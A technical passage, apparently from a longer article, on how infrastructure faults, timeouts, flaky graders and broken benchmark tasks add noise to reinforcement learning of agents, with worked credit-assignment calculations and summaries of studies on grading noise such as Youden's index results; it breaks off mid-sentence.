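An agent's commands run in a *container*, an isolated environment with limited memory. The system that manages containers guarantees each one a certain amount of memory and kills it if it reaches a set limit. If a developer sets the guarantee and the limit to the same value, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have continued normally.

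Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting enforced each task's recommended resources exactly, and the most generous had no limit. From the strictest to the most generous, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

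Most of the drop in errors came before success rose. Tripling the allowance cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but any change in success was within noise, because most of the attempts that the system had killed were going to fail anyway. Raising the allowance further cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4, because the agent could now install large libraries and run memory-hungry tests, which made the tasks easier. On SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

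Only the environment changed between the two settings, so the 6-point difference measures its effect. But a training run normally uses one setting, so this difference doesn't normally arise within a run. Errors within a setting are closer to luck because they affect some attempts and not others, though they also depend partly on the agent's choices. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a full set of data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. If the agent will face the same memory limit in use, training should teach it to avoid installing the full set of packages.

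Time limits raise the same difficulty. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed trials had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, two examples of a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. When they extended the limits up to 32-fold, a gap of about 20 points between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 mostly disappeared. An attempt can be slow because the agent writes too much or because the model provider's servers are busy, and a timeout doesn't show which. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because of server load, though they did not measure the effect. The Terminal-Bench team has since given every task in version 4.0 a limit of eight hours, which the strongest models now rarely reach.

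### How much repeated runs differ

Most published figures come from running a whole benchmark several times and comparing the scores. The largest such study, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in total. In each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, one combination with the model Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

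Some of the randomness that remains at temperature 0 comes from running the model, not from the environment. In one of the study's examples, two attempts at a task from the Django web framework produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged before any tool had returned anything. One continued "Let me search" and ended in broken code, while the other continued "Let me check" and solved the task. Software that runs a language model processes many requests together, and the size of the batch affects how numbers are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can decide between them.

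This variation changes the agent's choices, so it counts as policy randomness even though it doesn't come from deliberate sampling. The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points therefore includes both policy and environment randomness at every temperature.

A few percentage points may sound harmless. But a benchmark score averages hundreds of tasks, whereas group-relative training compares attempts at one task. If results on different tasks are independent and $v$ is the average variance of the reward on a single task, the standard deviation of the score over $N$ tasks is

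$$\operatorname{SD}(\text{score})=\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}.$$

One combination in the study, built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview, had an average score of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs. With 500 tasks, the average variance between attempts at the same task is $v=500\times0.015^2\approx0.11$. A reward that is 1 with probability 0.344 and 0 otherwise has a total variance of about 0.23, so roughly half of the variance is between attempts at the same task. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but another result from the study is consistent with it. In five attempts per task, this agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time, so more than a third of the tasks would produce both successes and failures.

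The models in that study are no longer close to the frontier. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and extend web applications, ran its evaluation three times with newer models. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 2.0 percentage points for web agents based on GPT-5-mini, also over three runs. The results from both papers mix the two sources of randomness, and three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. They suggest that better models can vary less between runs, though not necessarily.

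Mustahsan and colleagues separated variation within tasks from variation between them. They used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC),

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among attempts at the same task. An ICC of 1 means that every task always gives the same result. The agents answered each question 64 times. The questions were the 165 in the validation set of GAIA, a test of general assistants that has three levels of difficulty, and 50 from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

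| Model with web search | Questions | Success rate | ICC | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GAIA, level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | GAIA, level 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | GAIA, level 1 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.174 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.09 |

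A low ICC can come from uniformly difficult tasks as well as from inconsistent behaviour. Mustahsan and colleagues read the first row as a sign of an erratic agent, since 70% of the variance lies between attempts at the same question. But the last column shows that GPT-4o's results on a given question varied less than GPT-5's did. This suggests that GPT-4o's ICC is low because it failed nearly all of the hardest questions, which left little difference between them.

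For training, the relevant variance is within tasks, because the group average already removes differences in task difficulty. This variance includes the agent's sampling, changes in search results, timeouts counted as failures and possibly inconsistent verdicts from the language model that graded the answers, so it doesn't measure luck alone. Estimating luck's share requires several attempts under the same random events. Repeating a benchmark draws new random events every time, so it shows the size of the variance but not how much of it is due to luck.

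### Errors that repetition does not reveal

All these measurements detect randomness by looking for results that differ. A test that rejects a correct answer every time produces no difference at all. This is a *persistent error*, a defect of the task, and it responds to repetition in a completely different way. If one estimates the true quality of a piece of work by averaging $n$ independent gradings, the expected squared error is

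$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{n}.$$

Repeating the grading reduces random error but not systematic error. If a test wrongly fails a correct solution in 20% of runs, ten gradings will usually include both passes and failures, which reveals the inconsistency. If the test always fails that solution, even a thousand gradings will give the same wrong result.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had many such defects, although people had reviewed its tasks and language models had helped check them before release. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks using user reports, records of earlier attempts and AI auditors. They had maintainers review the proposed repairs. In 16 tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. Twelve tasks depended on something outside the benchmark, such as a software package, that had changed since release, and eight had unsuitable resources or settings.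 Some tasks had more than one problem.

The instructions for a database task called query-optimize specified PostgreSQL, but the tests required a different SQL dialect, Spark SQL, according to the announcement of the repairs (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The tests also required the agent to leave the database file unchanged, byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.

Repairing the tasks greatly changed some success rates. Averaged over the agents tested, success rose from 5.0% to 80.0% on a task that asks for a program valid in both C and Python, and from 0% to 53.3% on one that involves outlining cells in images. The old tests had often rejected valid solutions. On a typesetting task, the old tests accepted wrong outputs because a broken installation had left them without a correct answer for comparison, and the repair lowered success from 53.3% to 36.7%.

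Some agents' total scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. Persistent errors are therefore less harmful to someone who only wants to know which of two very different agents is better. This doesn't help in training, which compares attempts by the same agent at the same task. If the test rejects every correct solution, all the attempts receive zero and the computation is wasted. A test that enforces an unstated rule is worse if some attempts satisfy the rule by accident. Those attempts receive a positive advantage and the others a negative one, so the agent learns the rule. The measured luck is zero under both definitions, as it is for the port number that never changes.

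Other benchmarks have flaws like Terminal-Bench's. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions leave out, and others check so little that incomplete work passes. On τ-bench, the reward depends on whether the final database matches an expected one. Zhou and colleagues found that people who had played the customer judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of zero to be successful, and a third of the rewarded ones to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can misjudge the outcome too, but rerunning the database check would not reveal the disagreement.

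Whether an error looks random or persistent can depend on how widely the measurement is repeated. In the replay by Ding and colleagues, 23 of the 1,929 old verdicts disagreed with all six new runs. Seven of these followed a revision of the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated containers could not reach. The remaining seven came from a single Django task and had no known cause. They looked persistent because all six runs on one machine gave the same verdict, but they disappeared when the researchers repeated the grading on a second machine.

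## How a lucky or unlucky result misdirects credit over a long task

A training procedure that uses only the final reward treats an attempt that failed through bad luck the same as one that failed through bad work. In a short task this miscredits only a few actions, but in a long one a single accident can change the credit given to hundreds of actions, most of which had nothing to do with it.

### One outage in 200 steps

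Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task that it solves about half the time. In one attempt, it finds the bug and writes a sensible fix in the first 149 steps, and by then its chance of success is 0.9. At step 150 it calls a service to install a library, but the service fails and its chance of success drops to 0.1. The agent spends another 50 steps looking for a way around the problem and ends with a reward of 0.

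If four of the other seven attempts pass, the group mean is 0.5, and every action in the failed attempt gets an advantage of −0.5. That includes the 149 actions that had raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 before the outage, and the 50 actions afterwards, some of which may have been the best possible response to a broken service. The outage also changes the credit that the other attempts receive. If the service had worked and the attempt had passed, the group mean would have been 0.625, and the four other passing attempts would have received +0.375 instead of +0.5.

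The reward alone can't show what caused a failure. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) points out that the same failure can result from a wrong decision or from a correct one that went wrong in execution. *CLEANER* (2026) describes a similar problem in "noisy successes", where a faulty tool call and the later call that corrects it receive identical positive credit.

One might try counting only the rewards that come after each action. This is a standard way to reduce noise when rewards arrive throughout a task, since an action cannot affect a reward that the agent has already received. But if the only reward $R$ comes at the last step $T$, the sum of later rewards is

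$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k=R$$

for every step $t$, so all 200 actions keep the same credit. Discounting, which shrinks a reward by a fixed factor for each step between the action and the reward, doesn't solve the problem either. With a factor of 0.95, an action 50 steps before a success keeps 8% of the credit, even if it was the action that decided the result.

### What a value for each step would repair

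If we knew the value of every state in the failed attempt, we could use those values as baselines in place of the group mean, or we could credit each step with the change in value from one state to the next.

| Steps | Value before and after | Reward minus group mean | Reward minus value before the step | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–149 | 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.5 each | −0.5 at step 1, near −0.9 by step 149 | +0.4 in total |
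| 150, the service call | 0.9 to 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| 151–200 | 0.1 to 0 | −0.5 each | −0.1 at step 151 | −0.1 in total |

Using the value as a baseline makes the blame for the service call worse in this attempt, at −0.9 instead of −0.5. Over many attempts it is still the better baseline, because from a state with value 0.9 it gives an average squared weight of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a baseline of 0.5.

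*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra variance from a poor baseline grows with the square of its distance from the best one, and warns that in extreme cases the group mean can be worse than no baseline at all. This happens in the steps after the outage, where the value is about 0.1 and the average squared weight is 0.25 with the group mean but 0.10 with no baseline. These figures assume that the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues estimated values by grouping states with identical observations, and found that the mismatch between these values and the group mean could become increasingly severe as they allowed more turns.

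The change in value scores the first 149 actions much more accurately, because it credits them for the progress they made. But it still assigns −0.8 to the service call. That number is the sum of the call's advantage and the luck term for the service's response, which an ordinary value estimate does not separate. If calling the service was a reasonable step, its advantage was about zero and nearly all of the −0.8 was luck.

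The values also have to be estimated. Jiang and colleagues report that PPO, which uses a value network, was more stable than GRPO on long tasks but learned more slowly, because the network needs time to become accurate. If the network's only input is the agent's history, its estimates cannot reflect a service outage at step 100 until the agent calls the service at step 150. Zhang distinguishes decision errors from *information gaps*, where no available action could have supplied the missing information, and notes that most current credit-assignment methods do not address the difference.

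### How large the noise is

The 149 good actions will also occur in attempts that succeed, so the misplaced blame cancels out over enough attempts. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against the common view that GRPO reinforces bad steps because they sometimes appear in successful attempts. If an agent takes an action with probability $q$, and the action adds $r$ to the risk of failure, the action's average contribution to the advantage is $-q(1-q)r$. This is negative for any harmful action that the agent sometimes but not always takes.

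They still found that agents became more confident in some useless repeated actions during training. They attribute this to successive steps looking so alike that reinforcing a good action also raises the probability of similar bad ones. This problem is separate from luck, and finer-grained credit alone would not fix it. However, the cancellation they describe needs many attempts.

To see how many, let $u_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the gradient for step $t$. One attempt with $T$ steps contributes

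$$\hat g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t.$$

Each $u_t$ averages to zero given everything before it, which makes the gradients of different steps uncorrelated. If $\sigma^2$ is their average squared size, the squared size of the sum is $T\sigma^2$ on average. Assume also that $b$ is the expected reward and that $(R-b)^2$ is roughly unrelated to the gradients. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g\rVert^2\approx\operatorname{Var}(R)\,T\,\sigma^2.$$

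The variance of the update is this quantity minus the squared length of the average update. The subtracted term is usually much smaller, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sum to a random walk, and *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same linear growth. With 200 steps, the noise is typically $\sqrt{200}\approx14$ times as large as with a single step.

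The growth comes from adding up gradients, since a reward between 0 and 1 never has a variance above 0.25, however long the task. Zhang cautions that there is no "universal horizon-only multiplier", because the variance of the summed gradient also depends on the baseline, how the gradients vary together and which trajectories the agent produces.

The useful signal from one decision may be tiny. If an agent succeeds three times in four, its reward has a variance of 0.1875, which is the sum of the variances of all the skill and luck terms. Even with no luck at all, spreading that variance evenly over 200 actions gives each a typical advantage of only $\sqrt{0.1875/200}\approx0.03$, while the advantage that training assigns to each action has a typical size of $\sqrt{0.1875}\approx0.43$. Real tasks are less even, and Zhang cites evidence that only a small fraction of decisions strongly affect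 the result. This makes those decisions easier to learn and the rest harder than the average suggests.

Now suppose we want to find out which of two actions is better, and one of them raises the chance of success by $\delta=0.05$. With $n$ attempts for each action and a reward variance of $v=0.1875$ in both cases, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2v/n}$. Setting $\delta$ equal to two standard errors gives

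$$n=\frac{8v}{\delta^2}=\frac{8\times0.1875}{0.05^2}=600.$$

This number is *per action*, and it assumes that the attempts are independent, that both actions start from the same state, and that the policy does not change in the meantime. The standard is also lenient, because even with that many attempts, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Exceeding that threshold with 80% probability would take almost 1,200 attempts per action. The careful and hasty methods in the earlier service example are far easier to tell apart because their success rates differ by 0.3, and 15 attempts of each are enough to meet the same lenient standard.

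Environment randomness accounts for only part of the 600. If it accounts for a third of the variance, removing it would still leave 400. The rest comes from the agent's choices later in the attempt, which are also chance when we evaluate the action under comparison.

Training doesn't have to settle each comparison before updating the agent, because it can add up many weak updates that are mostly correct. The roughly 13,600 attempts in Mehta and colleagues' training run would be plenty for a habit worth 0.05 that all tasks share. But if a choice of the same importance arises in only one task, the eight attempts at that task are far too few.

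Tasks in which every step must succeed are harder still. *h1* (2025) finds that, when success on such a chain of steps is rare, the signal-to-noise ratio for one step is roughly proportional to the number of attempts times the probability of completing the whole chain. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, a chain of ten steps succeeds 11% of the time and a chain of twenty succeeds 1.2% of the time. The longer chain therefore needs about nine times as many attempts to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

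### False contrasts within a group

Luck can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose all $G$ attempts in a group are correct, and the grader wrongly fails each one independently with probability $q$. The group looks uniform only if the grader passes every attempt or fails every attempt. Sakib therefore gives the probability of a spurious difference as

$$1-(1-q)^G-q^G.$$

In a group of eight correct attempts, a grader that fails 2% of correct work creates a false difference 15% of the time. This rises to 34% at an error rate of 5% and 57% at 10%. Larger groups make a false difference more likely. With 16 correct attempts and a 10% error rate ($q=0.1$), it happens 81% of the time.

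At that error rate, the most common false contrast in a group of eight is one attempt wrongly scored as a failure. The group mean is 0.875, so the unlucky attempt gets −0.875 and the others get +0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.354, gives the −2.47 and +0.35 mentioned earlier. Training then makes every action in the unlucky attempt less likely, even though that attempt was as correct as the others.

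Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages and also makes their squares add up to 7 in every group of eight whose results are not all the same. Without the division, the squares add up to 0.875 for a group with one failure and 2 for a group with four. The division therefore gives a group whose results differ only because of a grading error as much total weight as a group whose results really split evenly.

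When every attempt in a group is correct, each is equally likely to be the unlucky one, so these errors cancel on average with or without the division. If the group also contains real failures, the errors may not cancel after the division.

False contrasts become more important as the agent improves. Suppose it actually succeeds 95% of the time and the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct work. About 66% of groups of eight attempts are then entirely correct and would produce no update with an accurate grader. Grading errors make more than half of these groups look mixed. Such falsely mixed groups make up 38% of all groups, while only 34% contain a real difference, so in most groups that produce an update, the differences in grades come only from grading errors. Keeping only groups with mixed results, as Dong and colleagues do, would not remove the falsely mixed ones. The false contrast would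 disappear if the same grading error affected all eight attempts.

A grader that sometimes passes incorrect work has the opposite effect. On a hard task, all eight attempts may be wrong. If one passes by accident, it receives +2.47 and the others receive −0.35.

### A rare action that gets lucky

GiGPO credits each step separately, which may avoid much of this problem. It looks for states that several attempts reached and compares what happened next in each attempt. But *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the comparison for one state may rest on very few attempts.

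In the paper's example, eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and also succeeds. The average reward is 0.875. GiGPO computes step-level credit by subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives B +0.38. The seven uses of A average −0.05 because the one failure gets −2.65. B therefore ranks above A based on a single result.

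If the good action succeeds with probability $p_+$ and the poor one with probability $p_-$, and the agent tries them $m$ times and once, the poor action comes out ahead with probability

$$p_-\bigl(1-p_+^m\bigr).$$

For $p_+=6/7$, $p_-=0.5$ and $m=7$, this is 0.33. Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that GiGPO can systematically over-reward rare lucky actions. "Systematically" is too strong, because the calculation leaves out the cases in which B fails. If B had failed in the example, it would have received −1.73. An action that succeeds half the time would average about −0.68, so training would still push the agent away from it on average, although the lucky result adds noise.

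That noise may still be harmful late in training. As the agent settles on a preferred action in each state, it tries the alternatives only once or twice. The share of states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, and the agent's reward fluctuated more in the later stages.

The proposed correction has two parts. First, it averages the results of each action and pulls that average towards the average for the state, more strongly if the agent has tried the action only a few times. For an action with average result $\bar G$ over $n$ attempts, in a state with average $\mu$, the corrected average is

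$$\tilde\mu=\frac{n\bar G+\kappa\mu}{n+\kappa},\qquad\kappa=2.$$

Second, it multiplies the credit by a reliability weight, which is small if results vary more among attempts that took the same action than between different actions.

In the example, the first part lowers B's average from 1 to 0.917 and raises A's from 0.857 to 0.861, so B still ranks first. The method then divides by the standard deviation of these corrected averages, which is only 0.03, and B's credit rises to +1.34. The reliability weight is about 0.02 and would cut this to +0.03. But in the experiments, the weight had a minimum of 0.5 for states that passed a few basic checks, which would leave B with +0.67, more than GiGPO gave it. The paper proves that the correction cuts such credit to a third or less when both methods divide by the same standard deviation, but here they divide by different ones.

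The method nevertheless performed better. Across three training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average success rose from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 percentage points. Either part of the correction alone raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score to almost 90%. Part of the benefit may simply come from averaging, because one unlucky use of a good action no longer receives −2.65 by itself.

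Later results on ALFWorld also suggest that neither kind of credit is enough alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixed credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step. A model of the same size scored 85.9% with only whole-attempt credit, 84.6% with only step-level credit and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. Giving more weight to step-level credit where the agent's response was less probable raised the score to 96.9%. That result comes from a single training run with twice as many updates as Li, Zhou and colleagues used. After the same number of updates as theirs, the score was 92.2%, about the same as their result.

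### Noise that depends on the agent's actions

The accidents discussed so far were equally likely whatever the agent did. Apart from the effects of dividing by the standard deviation, such noise leaves the average update pointing the right way and mainly slows learning. With a limited training budget, slower learning can still produce a worse agent. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that a 10% rate of random tool failures during training lowered performance even on a test without failures.

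An accident that is more likely after some actions than others changes what the agent learns. The careful method succeeds with probability 0.9 and the hasty one with probability 0.6. Suppose a time limit stops 40% of careful attempts and 5% of hasty ones, whether or not they were on course to succeed. The success rates become 0.54 and 0.57, so training favours the hasty method, and more attempts would only make that preference clearer. The agent should learn this preference if it will face the same limit in use, but not if the limit exists only to reduce the cost of training.

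Even a tool that fails at a constant rate can have this effect, because an approach with more calls will have more failures. Unless the agent learns to recover from them, training will favour approaches with fewer calls.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) measured a similar effect in a model that solved mathematics problems without tools. The training procedure cut off answers at about 8,000 tokens and gave them a reward of 0, even if they would have been correct. For a given problem, the expected reward is then

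$$P(\text{not cut off})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{not cut off}),$$

so the model can improve its score by writing better answers or merely shorter ones. At first, about 40% of answers were cut off. Over the first 100 training steps the overall score rose, but accuracy among the *complete* answers fell sharply. The early improvement came mainly from shorter answers.

Leaving the cut-off answers out of training did not help. Accuracy among complete answers rose, but more and more answers ran over the limit because the model was no longer penalized for it. In tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens, both approaches were equally accurate, so the researchers kept the penalty, which had also made the answers much shorter. In this case, the action-dependent noise pushed the model towards a useful habit.

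Developers of coding agents face the same choice, and the evidence conflicts. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that an earlier project, DeepSWE, found training more stable when it excluded attempts that ran out of time, turns or context. But in SWE-Master's own experiments, the same exclusion made the reward decline until training collapsed. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 0 to attempts that exhaust their budget of turns or tokens. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by contrast, deals with infrastructure faults, and describes a training system that keeps them out of the update. Excluding a fault is safest when its probability does not depend on the agent, because otherwise the exclusion can reward the agent for causing it.

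Discarding data can accidentally introduce a similar dependence. Liu, Wang and colleagues drop attempts that began too many policy versions ago, and train on a group only when all its attempts have finished. One overloaded machine was slow enough to push whole groups past the limit. Distributing the work more evenly cut dropped attempts from 27 to 0.8 per update. Under such a rule, a group can also miss the limit because one attempt takes many steps, so the remaining data would favour tasks and methods that finish quickly.

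Retries can misdirect credit further. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined a model with 3 billion parameters whose accuracy rose in training and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept using tools about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed to run. After a failed call, the model was more likely to make another call on the next turn. Retries were more common in attempts that ended in a wrong answer, so even successful recoveries often received negative credit. The training procedure also averaged over tokens, which gave longer attempts more weight. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

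That total is weaker evidence than it looks, because a constant negative weight on every token inside a call has no effect on average, for the same reason that a baseline is harmless. The weight can still add noise and discourage the token that *opens* a call, since that token is a choice between using a tool and not using one. A correction that kept the average credit for tool calls from going negative, and also trained the model on earlier calls from correct attempts, raised accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 percentage points. The gain supports the diagnosis but doesn't isolate the effect of negative credit, because the correction changed several things at once.

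## How much noise training withstands

Agents still improve when developers train them with flaky tests and unreliable services. The simplest theory of why covers only errors in the final grade. It gives an exact limit on those errors, beyond which more training makes a model worse.

### The point at which learning reverses

Suppose a grader fails correct work with probability $\delta_-$ and passes wrong work with probability $\delta_+$, whatever else is true of the work. Correct work then earns an average reward of $1-\delta_-$, and wrong work earns $\delta_+$. Statisticians call the difference Youden's index:

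$$J=1-\delta_--\delta_+.$$

A perfect grader has $J=1$. If a grader fails 10% of correct work and passes 20% of wrong work, correct work earns 0.9 on average and wrong work earns 0.2, so $J$ is the difference, 0.7. If the two error rates add up to more than 100%, wrong work earns more on average than correct work, and training favours wrong work.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this index to derive how a model's success rate changes under GRPO. In the simplest case, a response is either right or wrong. The model gives a wrong one with probability $w$, and a single adjustable number $z$ controls that probability through $w=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-w$ for a wrong response and $-w$ for a right one. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the recorded rewards makes the average advantage of right responses $J/\sigma$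 higher than that of wrong ones. The average push on $z$ is therefore $-w(1-w)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Any positive $J$ therefore leads to the same end point, a model that always succeeds, and noise affects only how long it takes to get there. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate".

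The result assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that errors depend only on whether the work is correct, that updates are small, and that each update uses fresh attempts from the current policy. It also assumes that training does not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With such a penalty, the success rate settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on $J$, so noise then lowers the final success rate too.

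To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems with randomly altered grades. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. In each run, the model went through the data twice and attempted each problem eight times per pass. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | Wrong code passed | Correct code failed | Success after training |
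|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was faster than expected from the formula. This may be because responses tend to grow longer as a model gets worse, and the training software gave zero reward to any over the length limit, which would lower $J$ further.

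The experiment supports the reversal at zero better than it supports the "rate, not fate" claim. Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, so it is unknown whether they would have caught up.

The two settings with $J=0.3$ also gave different results. Rad and colleagues connect this to a result about late training, but that result implies that the setting with only false passes should do better, and it did worse. The formula suggests a better explanation. Noise changes $\sigma$ as well as $J$, and when a model usually fails, false passes add much more variance than false failures do. At a success rate of 12.8%, learning should start at about 52% of the clean speed with only false failures and at 23% with only false passes. The measured gains were 40% of the clean gain with only false failures and 23% with only false passes. This comparison is rough because it treats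 all problems as equally hard, but it suggests that false passes slow learning more than false failures do on tasks an agent rarely solves.

### Flipping the grades of a coding model

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied how grading errors combine within a group. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and used another 90 for validation. The model made 16 attempts each time a problem came up, and the reward for each attempt was the fraction of three tests it passed.

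Four types of noise each flipped passes to failures and failures to passes with probability $p$. One type flipped each test result separately. The others flipped together all the results of one attempt, the results of one test for every attempt in the group, or every result in the group. The training code drew new flips each time a problem came up, and the validation tests had no added noise.

Flipping the whole group has a simple effect. Each reward $R_i$ becomes $1-R_i$ and the group mean $\bar R$ becomes $1-\bar R$, so the difference between them changes sign. The standard deviation stays the same. The advantage is therefore $A$ with probability $1-p$ and $-A$ with probability $p$, and its average is

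$$(1-p)A-pA=(1-2p)A.$$

In the date-parser group with two successes in eight attempts, a flip would turn the +1.73 for each success into −1.73. If flips occur with probability $p=0.2$, the average for each success is still $(1-2p) \times 1.73 = +1.04$. The factor $1-2p$ is also Youden's index for a grader whose two error rates both equal $p$.

The table gives the average score at two fixed points near the end of training. The intervals cover differences between training runs on the same 90 problems but not the extra uncertainty about new problems.

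| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
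| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At flip rates up to 20%, scores stayed within 1 point of the clean runs, though the intervals allow losses of about 3 points or more. The sharp drop at 40% is less surprising given how flips affect the updates. A flip reverses an update without making it smaller, so the average update shrinks while the noise stays about as large. Keeping the same ratio between them at flip rate $p$ takes roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many groups, or 2.8 times as many at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

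These runs had many groups to average over. At 48 problems per step, each problem had come up about 33 times by the last measurement, giving the model more than 500 attempts at it. The clean runs reached their best scores after about 210 of the 260 steps on average, which left slower runs some time to catch up. The models of Rad and colleagues made only 16 attempts per problem, and even at $J=0.7$ they lost more than a quarter of the clean gain. The models and problems also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a theory in which noise mainly slows learning.

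The experiment may also overstate how well the model learned to write correct code from noisy grades. A response without a properly marked block of code received −0.25, and the noise never changed this penalty. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished an answer, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot fully separate this from improvement in writing correct code. In one exploratory setting, the grades carried no information about correctness on average, yet the score rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.781, compared with a best clean score of 0.900.

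### Shared errors and separate errors

At a noise rate of 10%, errors that affected the whole group lowered the best score less than errors that affected attempts separately. The best score averaged 0.900 in clean runs, 0.891 over six runs with whole-group flips, and 0.893 over two runs with flips of one test across the group. It averaged 0.864 with flips of a whole attempt and 0.854 with flips of single test results, over two runs each. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did better with group-wide errors, but most of its settings had only one run.

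All four kinds of noise give an attempt the same average reward, but they affect comparisons within the group differently. If all 16 attempts are correct, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves them tied, so the model doesn't learn anything from them. Separate errors on individual attempts usually create the false contrasts described earlier.

A real fault that hits a whole group is unlikely to turn every failure into a success. It is more likely to make every attempt fail, which erases the comparison without reversing it. Plesner and colleagues tried something close to this in a sweep that drew false failures and false passes separately, each for the whole group. If no response lacks a code block, the advantage becomes

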